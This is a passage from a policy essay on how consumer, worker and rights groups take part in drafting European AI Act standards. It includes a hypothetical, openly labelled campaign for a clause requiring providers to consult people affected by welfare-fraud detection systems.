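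It can't show anyone the confidential drafts, so the editors refer readers to their national standards bodies for details.

The task group also planned indicators so that each working group could measure how inclusive it was. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) said in June that a coming edition would include the results of the questionnaire on JTC 21's membership. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the results were on an internal platform, along with several measures the task group had proposed in response. It did not say what the measures were, and outsiders apparently could not read them.

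Outsiders got closest to a draft in April 2025, when the task group and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative led by the Alan Turing Institute, held an online workshop for selected civil society organisations from several countries. The two had held a public webinar in February. At the workshop, the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure, and the participants gave their views. This was rather like an Arria-formula meeting, since the people with power over the text listened to invited guests outside the formal proceedings and did not have to act on what they heard. The timing was good, though, because the standard was still at an early stage and its public enquiry was many months away.

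The committee's formal meetings also became somewhat more open to such groups. More than 160 people attended the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, Norway, in person or online. ANEC, ETUC, Small Business Standards and the children's rights group 5Rights reported on their work there.

### ANEC's nine experts

ANEC may send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group, but it has no vote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a lone consumer representative might be unable to influence a group dominated by industry experts with votes behind them. ETUC made the same complaint in slides from a CEN-CENELEC event for committee officers, calling its right to give an opinion on a standard "nice to have" but with "limited teeth" (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It added that it could try to influence votes through the national standards bodies, but did not have an expert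 for each of the 34 countries.

In February 2025 ANEC began building such a network. With philanthropic money from the European AI & Society Fund, it recruited nine consumer specialists from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and talked with staff from the Commission's AI Office and from CEN-CENELEC. The plan was for them to join the national committees that decide how each country votes, and to work with ANEC's existing AI experts on comments to submit in their own countries.

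This was a well-designed attempt to get round the lack of a vote. The eight countries account for about half the population counted when CEN and CENELEC vote on a standard for the AI Act. Nobody can influence Germany's position without being on its committee or knowing a member, although one consumer specialist on a committee full of company employees will not decide how the country votes.

The fund also paid for a public training session on 3 October 2025. The session's organisers presented a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights, and worked through a case on AI in financial services. ANEC wanted civil society organisations to use the checklist when commenting on drafts. Their first chance came four weeks later, when the public enquiry opened on EN 18286, the quality management standard.

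ANEC worked on AI standards with the consumer organisation BEUC from 2022 to 2024, with money from the Mercator Foundation. Much of the effort to widen participation has therefore depended on temporary grants from charities. The nine specialists were to stay active throughout 2025, but at the end of that year the drafters of several important standards had not finished a working draft, so the specialists would be most useful in the years after their original funding.

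Public money has helped too. EU funding for the Annex III organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, as more laws came to rely on standards, and the Commission has separately paid for projects to help civil society and small firms take part. Grants to individuals can put them in influential positions. In its entry for EN 18286, the CEN and CENELEC standard, StandICT lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor. But a grant to an expert doesn't guarantee any particular group a voice, which the proposal to widen Annex III was mainly meant to do.

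Training has limits. Saint-Aubin told the Ada Lovelace Institute that trade unionists who try standards work with little preparation often give up because the process confuses them. Mary Towers, another trade unionist, organised a training session with ETUC, after which several colleagues were interested enough to attend one workshop. ETUC has since published a handbook and a video on standards at work. ANEC advises newcomers that many organisations will have to hire an expert, which is realistic, but most small charities can't afford one.

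### SC 42 and IEEE

Most of this activity took place in Europe, but much of the text still came from SC 42, the international committee. Eight of the eleven AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025 were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

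SC 42 held its 2025 plenary meetings in Delhi and Sydney. The inclusiveness newsletter's team could not get to Sydney in October, so they compiled their report from the meeting documents. The list of projects included guidance on human oversight, on AI that nudges people towards particular choices and on "societal concerns and ethical considerations". JTC 21 had discussed working with SC 42 on the last of these, which could give European civil society a way to contribute.

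A trade unionist, Saint-Aubin, had already had some influence on ISO's work. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the agenda of the ISO working group on trustworthiness. The group tended to think about the UN's development goal on industry and innovation. Saint-Aubin helped plan its future work and found places in the plan for the goal on decent work.

IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards, is easier to enter because an organisation can join directly rather than through a national body. Koene chaired an IEEE group on algorithmic bias and noticed that people without a technical background made unusual contributions. Social scientists led the work of identifying who might be affected, and looked beyond the groups the law already protects. Koene found that lived experience could be civil society representatives' most valuable contribution.

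### Has any of their wording survived?

IEEE also provides the best-documented example of text included at the suggestion of outsiders. Participants without computer science backgrounds suggested two annexes to the draft on bias, one on cultural differences in what people regard as bias and one on the law in different jurisdictions. The annex on culture was meant to help companies adjust their risk assessments for different places. Koene said that neither annex would have been included without these participants' suggestions.

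This is good evidence because the chair had no obvious reason to exaggerate other people's role. But the participants suggested subjects, and it is unclear how much of the wording they wrote. They also did not necessarily represent organisations. An IEEE standard has no special status under the AI Act, since the Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC for standards.

Tracing a clause of a JTC 21 or SC 42 document back to a consumer, worker or rights organisation is much harder. The most promising candidate is EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC's experts contributed to it from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but the announcement doesn't credit them with any specific clause. ANEC or ETUC would be obvious sources for the annex on consulting affected people that appeared in a draft, but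 an academic or a company could have written it just as easily.

Neither the Commission's long reply to the Ombudsman nor ETUC's newsletters of June and November 2025 name a clause that came from civil society. ETUC had good reason to report a success in a newsletter meant to encourage people to join, although the confidentiality rules may have stopped it. No proposal from these organisations has been documented from first suggestion to published or rejected wording. They may still have changed the standards, since an expert who persuades a group to replace "should" with "shall" may leave no public trace.

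Outsiders could follow the drafting of ISO 26000 much better than they can follow the drafting of a JTC 21 standard, because ISO published the comments. JTC 21 does not release its drafts or comments, and outsiders usually have to buy the finished standard.

The organisations may also have succeeded in keeping some things out of standards. Unions, for example, would rather negotiate some questions with employers than have a technical standard settle them. Leon Smith described a long discussion in another committee about whether an international standard on bias should define fairness. The group decided against including a definition because the meaning of fairness varied too much between cultures. Whether affected people lost out depends on which definition the standard would have used.

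### Late drafts and shorter procedures

The committee had fallen badly behind schedule by the second half of 2025. The table below compares what ETUC's newsletter reported in June and in November. A committee draft is a version that committee members comment on before the public enquiry.

| Standard | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Committee draft out for ballot | Public enquiry, open until 22 January 2026 |
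| Risk management | Committee draft out for ballot | Group still dealing with requests to reconsider its decisions |
| Datasets and bias (two standards) | Ballots planned for August | Working drafts tentatively expected in December |
| Cybersecurity | Public enquiry expected in July | Commission and committee leaders previewing the draft |
| Trustworthiness | Committee draft | Split into two standards, with work continuing |

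In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work adopted what it called exceptional measures. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. ETUC also reported that the board had asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish drafting the six most delayed standards before the full working groups saw the text for final comments.

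Outsiders lose fairly little from dropping the formal vote, because nobody can change the text at that stage, but they do lose their last chance to persuade national bodies to reject a standard. The CEN standard EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, according to its catalogue entry.

The small drafting groups were probably worse for newcomers. ANEC had spent 2025 preparing nine people to join the work, and the board then asked the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts with people who were already taking part. The standard on bias was probably one of the six, since it was among the most delayed, and it matters more than most to people whom AI systems score or rank. Some experts in the working groups also objected to the board's decisions, and the committee's chair prepared a plan that was supposed to take account of their concerns.

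About two weeks earlier, the same board had postponed all new projects, except those the Commission had requested, until the public enquiries on the requested standards were over. The pause could have delayed several ideas on JTC 21's list, including guidance on handling ethical problems during an AI system's life. It should not have affected a project on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, which was already under way.

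The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management draft, lasted the usual twelve weeks, but it overlapped with others. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, an organisation that wanted to comment on everything would have had to read that draft, another on the skills of professional AI ethicists and an international draft on the records AI systems keep. Large companies can give each draft to a different employee, but a consumer group with one AI expert has to choose which ones to read.

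### A later deadline for the law

The standards counted as late partly because companies needed them by August 2026, when most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone those rules. Standalone high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The rules for other high-risk systems, mainly those built into products that EU safety law already covers, apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year when the Act takes full effect.

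Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels merely gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but civil society organisations might value the time more. The postponement greatly weakens the argument for finishing drafts in small groups, though it does not lengthen any public enquiry. It also makes affected people wait longer for the law's protection.

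CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to be finished, in July 2026. In *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC had expected the risk management standard to reach public enquiry soon after it, and the rest to follow. Because the standards on bias and datasets are late, anyone who still hopes to influence them has more time to do so.

### Other ways to write the rules

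The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested that the Commission write common specifications, which the AI Act allows. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. It was worried about the delays and was considering other measures, such as guidance for companies. It said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Such guidance might be easier for affected people to influence. In autumn 2025, for example, the Commission consulted the public on guidelines and a code of practice about telling people when they are dealing with AI. The consultation lasted only five weeks, but citizens and civil society organisations could take part directly, without having to find out which national standards body to write to or pay for a draft. The Commission would still decide what to do with their answers.

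Widening Annex III would require changing Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission published an evaluation of the regulation in June 2025, which is normally a step towards revising an EU law. The evaluation found that the Annex III organisations took part in more technical work than before, but that weak and scattered participation in individual countries reduced their influence. In February 2026 there were still only four Annex III organisations, with the same remits as in 2012.

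The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its paper *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for more money, training and simpler access for small firms, trade unions and civil society. The EESC also wants clearer rules for how technical committees work, and it wants the public to be able to read standards more easily. It insists that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining.

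These requests would mostly help organisations that already have some access. More money for ETUC would help workers, but it would not give benefit claimants or migrants an organisation of their own in JTC 21. That would require the new categories the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to use EU law to open up the process. In its July 2025 complaint, it asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its expert groups, the panels that advise it on policy. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the affiliations of the people who draft harmonised standards, consultants would have to name their clients, and the public could read minutes and working documents. The Commission would also do more to balance the interests represented on the committees.

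The legal argument rested partly on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. The Ombudsman asked how this position fitted with the judgment. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that its statement had been quoted incompletely, and accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. This helped the complainant, because it is hard to ask an institution to improve a process it denies responsibility for.

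The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups because their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a Microsoft employee could name Microsoft and stay on the committee. The Commission's only response on publishing membership and documents was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN and CENELEC's members do sell drafts and standards, but they would hardly lose customers by publishing a list of committee members' employers.

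In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to meet the Commission to find out whether it had any legal means of requiring more openness. That November she cleared the Commission of maladministration, finding that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

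Two days after the decision, the European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which emphasised her suggestions for more openness. The Commission does not have to follow them, and CEN and CENELEC, as private bodies, were not the subject of the inquiry.

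## Testing the 1325 method on an AI standard

Nobody seems to have proposed the drafting of Resolution 1325 as a model for AI standards, so the comparison below is new and critics have not yet tested it. The nearest proposals borrow the resolution's content. In May 2026 Jamila-Aisha Sanguila, who founded a women's peace organisation in the southern Philippines, argued in Diplomatic Courier that AI governance should be based on the women, peace and security agenda from the start. Sanguila wants women to have real authority over AI in conflict zones, including the power to audit it, and thinks an advisory role would change nothing. New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, complains that few AI governance frameworks follow the agenda's principles, but focuses mainly on preventing conflict. Neither discusses who drafts technical standards.

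The campaign described here is invented, but the standard, the committee and the dates are real.

### A clause for people wrongly accused of welfare fraud

Suppose a city uses a program to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and the program often picks people who have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam had such a system, and *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was biased against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters. In the invented case, some of the people wrongly accused form a group with a local advice centre. They want the companies that build these programs to ask people like themselves what can go wrong, and to record what changed as a result. They don't expect a standards committee to ban the programs.

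The obvious place for this is the European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, which JTC 21 is writing to support the AI Act. The draft for public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. It sets out how the provider of an AI system should identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria for that decision, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. A firm that sells fraud-detection software would therefore set its own limit on false accusations, and this is where the group most wants a say. Its clause might read:

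> Before setting or changing its criteria for acceptable risk, the provider shall consult affected persons, or organisations that affected persons have chosen to represent them. The provider shall repeat the consultation at each review of the risk management system. For each consultation, the provider shall record in the risk management file:
>
> a) whom the provider consulted and how it found them;
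>
> b) which risks and remedies they raised;
>
> c) what the provider changed as a result, or why it changed nothing.

A provider that skipped the consultation could not claim to follow the standard. An auditor could check the clause by confirming that the file contains the three items, without having to judge whether the provider had listened sincerely.

A practical weakness of the clause is that a software company may never meet a welfare claimant, since the city sends the letters and hears the complaints. Nobody has suffered from the new program before its first launch, either. The company would have to find people whom an older system had accused, probably through the city or an advice centre, and do a second round once the program was in use. The draft already has a section on collecting and reviewing information after a system goes on the market, so the second round would not need a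 new procedure.

### Agreed language

The 1325 coalition took wording from 45 documents, but a handful is enough for one clause. *Civic space update*, from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), points out that some UN human rights treaties oblige states to consult the people affected when they implement those treaties. The clearest example is the disability convention, to which the EU is a party. The AI Act also has useful passages, and the committee's own drafts have more.

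| What the clause needs | Existing wording | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders help to choose risk measures | AI Act, recital 65: providers should involve "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant | A recital explains the law but does not bind anyone |
| Affected people take part through representatives | AI Act, recital 96, on assessing a system's impact on rights | Optional, and meant for organisations that use AI systems |
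| Consultation is a duty | Disability convention, Article 4(3): states must "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people | Binds states, and only towards disabled people |
| Consultation is part of managing risk | ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management | Guidance only |
| Consultation can show whether a safeguard works | Draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, October 2025 | A note that lists it as one option |
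| The provider keeps a file | Definition of "risk management file" in the draft risk standard | No mention of consultation |
| The provider explains its choices | AI Act, recital 65 | No mention of advice it rejected |

Most of this wording is in recitals, notes and guidance, the closest equivalents in standards and EU law to a UN resolution's preamble. The group would therefore face the same problem as the coalition. It could easily show that everyone accepts the principle of consulting people, but it would find much less support for item (c), the duty to record why the provider changed nothing.

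A second difficulty is that the members of the standards committee, JTC 21, may never have agreed to the wording quoted to them. The coalition could tell a diplomat that his own government had accepted a phrase at Beijing. But an engineer from a software company who sits on JTC 21 never accepted recital 65 of the AI Act, and may see it as a problem for the legal department. Quoting agreed wording works better on the Commission, which proposed the Act and reviews the drafts, and on the committee when it has used the wording itself.

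CEN's draft of EN 18286 is valuable for that reason. It defined an "affected person" as anyone an AI system affects directly or indirectly, through intended use or foreseeable misuse. It also defined "verification" as a check, with evidence, that requirements have been met, and credited that definition to an unfinished version of the risk management standard. A note to the definition listed ways of checking risks to fundamental rights, one of which was consultation with people who might be affected "or their proxies, including civil society organizations".

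But when the risk management standard itself went out for enquiry seven months later, it had a plainer definition of "verification", adapted from ISO's quality vocabulary, and no note. The reason is unclear. The drafters had also rearranged the annexes, so the idea may survive elsewhere in the text. Even so, agreed language is less secure in a draft standard than at the UN, where no one can withdraw a paragraph of the Beijing Platform.

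The missing note also gives the group an argument about consistency, which engineers would respect. The two standards belong together, and the Commission checks that they fit. If the note is still in the published EN 18286, the same word has a fuller meaning in one standard than in the other, and the group can ask the committee to make them match. Nobody has to take a position on the rights of welfare claimants to agree to that.

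Precedents from other committees could help a little. CEN's *prEN 17161*, a draft on designing accessible products and services, has annexes on user involvement and other matters. The risk management draft also takes its definition of "international norms of behaviour" from ISO 26000, the guide to social responsibility that NGOs and unions helped to write. ISO declared that guide unsuitable for regulatory use, but its definition now appears in a draft meant to support EU law.

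### The coalition and its sponsors

About six NGOs, most of them with professional staff in New York, were enough for a Council resolution. The claimants' group would need similar partners and could find them in JTC 21 among ETUC, ANEC and Equinet. It could start its comments from the fundamental rights checklist that ANEC describes in *Ongoing and past projects*.

These partners would probably disagree about something, as the 1325 coalition did about militarism. A trade union may want employers to negotiate with workers rather than consult them. Small Business Standards leads the working group that writes this standard, and its members would worry about the cost to a firm with ten employees. The group could address that by letting small firms consult a shared panel, and the claimants would give up very little.

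The clause needs two sponsors, because different people control the text at different stages. While the working group is drafting, any expert in it can propose a sentence, and Equinet's expert would be a natural choice. At the enquiry, a national standards body has to submit the clause as a comment and defend it. Namibia did both jobs in 2000, and its month-long Council presidency also let it set the date and subject of the debate. No national body has that much control in JTC 21. The convenor and editor of a working group come closest, so their support may matter more than a government's.

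The Dutch standards body would make a reasonable second sponsor. What happened in Rotterdam gives the Dutch a reason to care about false accusations, much as Namibia's history gave its diplomats a reason to care about women in peace operations. Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Dutch government has also published a method for assessing an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation, already takes part in JTC 21. However, industry had a majority on the Dutch committee at the last count, so the group could not assume the committee's support.

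An outsider can also join a delegation. Hill's thesis mentions that Canada and Ireland regularly took NGO advisers to arms control meetings, and that an American academic had sat behind Kyrgyzstan's nameplate at nuclear non-proliferation talks for five years. This was unusual in diplomacy, but it is ordinary in standards-setting, where delegates seldom work for a government. An adviser to the claimants' group who joined the Dutch committee could eventually present the clause in person, which nobody in the 1325 coalition could do in the Council.

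### Testimony, lobbying and secrecy

Testimony transfers well to AI standards. At the April 2025 workshop with the editors of this standard, a woman who had spent a year proving she had not committed fraud could have told them how the accusation reached her, which documents she had to find, and what happened to her rent in the meantime. Engineers need these details to estimate how severe a harm is.

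Her account could also have more effect on the text than the testimony of October 2000, which came when the resolution was nearly finished. The draft standard has an annex with examples of how a hazard leads to a harm, and a false accusation of fraud would fit there. The annex is not binding, but a provider that has never thought about welfare claimants may well look there for an example close to its own product.

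The coalition had a separate argument for each delegation, and the group would need one for each kind of member. A company might want to learn of a fault before a newspaper reports it. A public authority would want to avoid having to repay thousands of people. The Commission should care that the standard matches the law. These arguments are sound, but they have the drawback Cohn saw in praising women as an "untapped resource". A company that consults people because it is useful can stop when it learns nothing useful, which is one reason to require consultation.

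Hiding its role, however, would gain the group almost nothing. The 1325 coalition hid its authorship from the governments most likely to object, but in JTC 21 the people most likely to object sit in the working group and see who proposes what. The committee's confidentiality rules exclude only the public, including most welfare claimants, so secrecy would hide the clause from the group's own supporters but not from its opponents.

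### The enquiry and the vote

The working group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, so the clause should have reached an expert by the spring or summer of that year. If it failed then, the enquiry offered another chance. A useful comment identifies the numbered line in the draft, gives a reason and supplies replacement text. An organisation that writes only that the standard should respect human rights leaves the editor to draft the wording, much as a list of demands would have left that work to Namibia.

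The comment periods would have been awkward for a campaign across several countries. The Swedish standards body took comments from 11 May to 1 July (SIS, 2026), and its Finnish counterpart from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026). Germany's enquiry ran later, from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists the draft at €173.40 and up. To submit the same comment in all three countries, the group would have needed its text in May and volunteers until November.

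Getting several countries to submit the same comment would have been worth the effort. Repeating a comment can work, as it did when identical objections got "sexual orientation" removed from ISO 26000, though that is an unpleasant example for rights campaigners.

The group would also have to decide whether to mention its fallback of restoring the missing note. If it submitted only the note, it would repeat the 1325 coalition's mistake over militarism and give up the stronger demand before anyone had refused it. If it submitted both, a tired committee would pick the easier one. It would do better to submit only the full clause and keep the note for the meeting that deals with comments, which commenters can ask to attend. That meeting may be short, as ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee's new calendar put strict time limits on this stage.

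Diplomats weakened the NGOs' demands in 2000 with phrases such as "where appropriate". A standards committee would find that harder, because a standard for the AI Act must leave no room for arbitrary choices. It could more easily weaken the clause by changing "shall" to "can" or by moving it to an annex marked "informative". The draft already has such an annex on fundamental rights, with a section on setting criteria for acceptable interference with them. The clause would most probably end up there, perhaps with only a duty to keep a record left in the main text.

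National bodies then vote on the standard as a whole, not on the clause separately. If the clause had been removed, the group could ask friendly bodies to reject the standard, but welfare claimants would then lose the rest of it or wait longer for it, and companies would blame them for the delay. The women's coalition had nobody to appeal to once the Council had voted, but this group would do better to approach the Commission, which still has to decide whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It could argue that a text without any duty to consult falls short of recital 65.

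A real group that started in December 2026 would be too late for those three enquiries. It could try to influence the unfinished standards on bias and data, or wait for a revision of this one.

### Why companies have more reason to resist

Naraghi-Anderlini told IPI Global Observatory that some diplomats saw Resolution 1325 as symbolic rather than operational. That disappointed the campaigners, but it must have helped them get the votes, because a government that expects a text to change nothing has little reason to fight over it.

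No company could treat the clause as symbolic, because it would have to find people to consult, probably pay them, and delay a product if they raised a serious problem. Item (c) is worse for the company. If people warned it that its program would confuse two siblings with the same surname, and it wrote down why it did nothing, the first person wrongly accused would have strong evidence against it. Companies might accept a duty to consult and still fight the duty to record. The group should expect that, because the consultation would have no force without the record.

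Companies also want the standard, and they might accept a burden that is clear and the same for every competitor. This gives the group some bargaining power, but less than the companies have, because claimants need the standard too.

The length of the risk management draft can both hurt and help the group. Resolution 1325 has eighteen paragraphs, which a diplomat could read in a few minutes. The draft runs to about seventy pages, depends on another unfinished standard for some of its requirements, and has to agree with several more. A change to one definition may undo the clause without anyone mentioning it, so the group needs somebody to read every version, and volunteers give up that sort of work first. But a new sentence also attracts less attention in a longer document, and a committee in a hurry may accept one that is well drafted.

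Time probably matters most. The coalition needed less than eight months, but the risk management standard had only just completed its enquiries three and a half years after the Commission's first request. People who have recently faced a false accusation of fraud have debts and appeals to deal with, and few could follow a committee for that long. Professional staff could, which is how they can end up running the campaign for the people affected.

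Twenty-nine national bodies vote on the standard, compared with fifteen governments on the Security Council, but the group can win a clause without visiting them all. It needs an expert in the working group, a sympathetic editor, and matching comments from perhaps four or five countries, preferably including large ones. However, large technology companies already have staff on many of the national committees, so they can organise matching comments against the clause with a few emails.

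### Objections to using the model

One objection to involving welfare claimants is that most of them probably could not explain how a model estimates the probability of fraud, and a committee that writes test procedures needs people who can. But the draft leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, and knowledge of statistics does not settle that. The European Ombudsman similarly observed, on opening the inquiry into the AI standards, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

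A stronger objection is that someone who has been falsely accused knows what it did to her, but not why the program selected her or whether it selected other immigrants more often. To find that out, someone has to examine the system. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society to audit these systems, and criticise the AI Act for giving them no access to data or models. An audit with proper access would detect discrimination more reliably than any consultation. Because audits and consultations provide different information, the group should ask lawmakers for audits too, rather than treat its clause as a substitute.

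Defenders of the standards bodies say they are already open to everyone, which is nearly true formally. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21. But under that article, an interested reader outside the process asked whether the draft was available anywhere. If someone who follows a specialist newsletter about AI standards could not find the text, somebody at an advice centre is unlikely to find it.

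In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC asks for this openness in practice. It calls for free access to the work, no barriers for disabled people, public money for national stakeholder organisations, and easier commenting at the enquiry. These changes would make the defence much more convincing, and a group of claimants would have less need of the 1325 method.

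Gibbings's criticism of the women's coalition applies here too, because professionals near the decision-makers would again speak in other people's place. Equality bodies and unions know more about standards than claimants do, and they would do most of the talking. The clause partly invites this by letting a provider consult organisations. The wording "organisations that affected persons have chosen" is meant to stop a company from picking an agreeable charity, whereas the note in the EN 18286 draft would accept any proxy. But people accused of fraud are often ashamed and seldom know one another, so in many towns they may not have chosen any organisation. Under the stricter wording, a company could then honestly report that it had found nobody to consult.

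Hidden drafting is the only part of the method that the group should give up. An organisation can hardly support Corporate Europe Observatory's demand to know who drafts these standards while concealing which clauses it wrote. The women's coalition had a tactical excuse for hiding its drafting that does not apply in JTC 21. The group should still keep claimants' names confidential, because they may be in dispute with the authority that pays their benefits.

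### Do rights decisions belong in standards at all?

The hardest objection to answer is that affected people should not help write these standards, because private bodies should not make decisions about fundamental rights. If those decisions belong to legislatures, a welfare claimant who joins the committee makes it look more legitimate than it is.

Ho-Dac, a law professor who has volunteered on the French AI standards committee, argues that standards bodies have neither the political authority nor the expertise to regulate rights. They work by agreement among the interested parties who turn up, without a parliamentary debate. Ho-Dac adds that companies are often the first to point out these limits, probably because they would like to avoid the subject of rights.

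Ho-Dac nevertheless concludes that the standards should deal with rights. A provider that must respect rights needs a method for working out which ones its product threatens and how to reduce the danger, and the law cannot give that much detail for every product. In Ho-Dac's view, a standard may describe how to assess an interference with rights, but only the law may set how much interference is acceptable.

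The clause does not cross that line, because it requires a conversation and a record but sets no limit on how many false accusations a city may make. If the group asked the committee for a limit of one in a hundred, it would be asking engineers and companies to decide how many innocent people a city may accuse, and they might choose one in ten.

But the draft standard is not so clearly on the right side. It leaves each provider to set its own limit. If Ho-Dac is right that the law should decide, this is worse than a limit set by the committee, because a single company makes the decision. A consultation would improve that decision but wouldn't make it legitimate. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, whom Ho-Dac cites, suggests that lawmakers write binding rules themselves, for instance on which kinds of bias to prohibit. That would be better for welfare claimants than any clause in a standard.

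So the objection is right about where the decision belongs, but that doesn't mean affected people should stay away. CEN and CENELEC will publish the standard whether or not any claimant takes part, just as ISO published its guide to social responsibility without Greenpeace. A group that stays out avoids complicity but has no effect on what companies do in the meantime. It should take part with a narrow aim and say publicly that parliament should set the limits. In EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, digital rights groups made the compatible demand that harmonised rules on AI should not displace national laws on equality, transparency and other rights.

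The risk of lending legitimacy remains. A company could advertise that it had consulted the people its product affects, and leave out that they all told it not to sell the product. Item (c) of the clause gives some protection, because the file would contain the advice and the company's reasons for ignoring it, but the public would not see the file. The group might want to add that the provider must give the people it consulted a copy of the record and let them publish it.

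A public questionnaire may suit these claimants better than the standard. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public authorities to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and the Commission's AI Office is supposed to provide a template questionnaire for this. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked for a public consultation on the template. ENNHRI (2025) calls stakeholder involvement essential to such assessments. A question in the template about whom the authority had consulted would apply to the city, which accuses people, while the standard applies mainly to the software company. The template would also come from a public institution that voters can hold to account, at least indirectly.

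### Safeguards against the faults of 1325

The women's coalition dropped some demands without going back to the NGOs it had consulted. The claimants' group and its partners could avoid this with a written mandate. Before the campaign begins, organisations that claimants have joined or elected would approve the text of the clause and mark which parts the negotiators may give up. They might let the negotiators accept the shared panel for small firms but not the loss of item (c). If the committee offered something outside the mandate, the negotiators would have to ask the organisations again.

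There will not be time to ask claimants again during a meeting with strict time limits, so the mandate should cover the likely offers in advance, including an offer of an informative annex. A small elected panel of claimants, available by telephone during the meetings, could deal with the rest. The campaign should pay the panel's members, since company experts are paid for the same work and people on benefits cannot be expected to do it for free.

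Confidentiality makes a mandate harder to carry out, because negotiators may not circulate the committee's drafts. But the group can publish its own clause before giving it to anyone in JTC 21. Claimants could then read and criticise it, which most women's groups could not do with the NGOs' draft of Resolution 1325. The group should also name the authors and say who paid for the work, which ISO required NGOs to tell one another when they drafted ISO 26000.

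At the end, the group should publish a record of what it asked for, what the committee accepted, and what the group dropped on its own initiative and why. The last part is most lacking in the history of Resolution 1325, for which Cohn had to rely on interviews and archives. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, the group could not report what individual members said in meetings, but it could print its own proposal next to the finished standard, subject to copyright, and let claimants judge the difference.

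The group should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. If the clause ends up in an informative annex, companies may still advertise that the standard provides for consulting affected people. The group would have to be ready to say publicly that the standard does not require consultation, even if this might annoy the committee members who had helped. Committing to this in writing at the start would help the group resist the reluctance to cross friendly insiders that Cohn saw in the NGO Working Group.

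The last fault is that there is no date for reporting back. The standard's next revision, probably after about five years, would give the group another chance, but the group would need evidence by then. It could ask providers each year how many consultations they had held and what they had changed. Some would refuse to answer, and the group could submit their names to the next enquiry.
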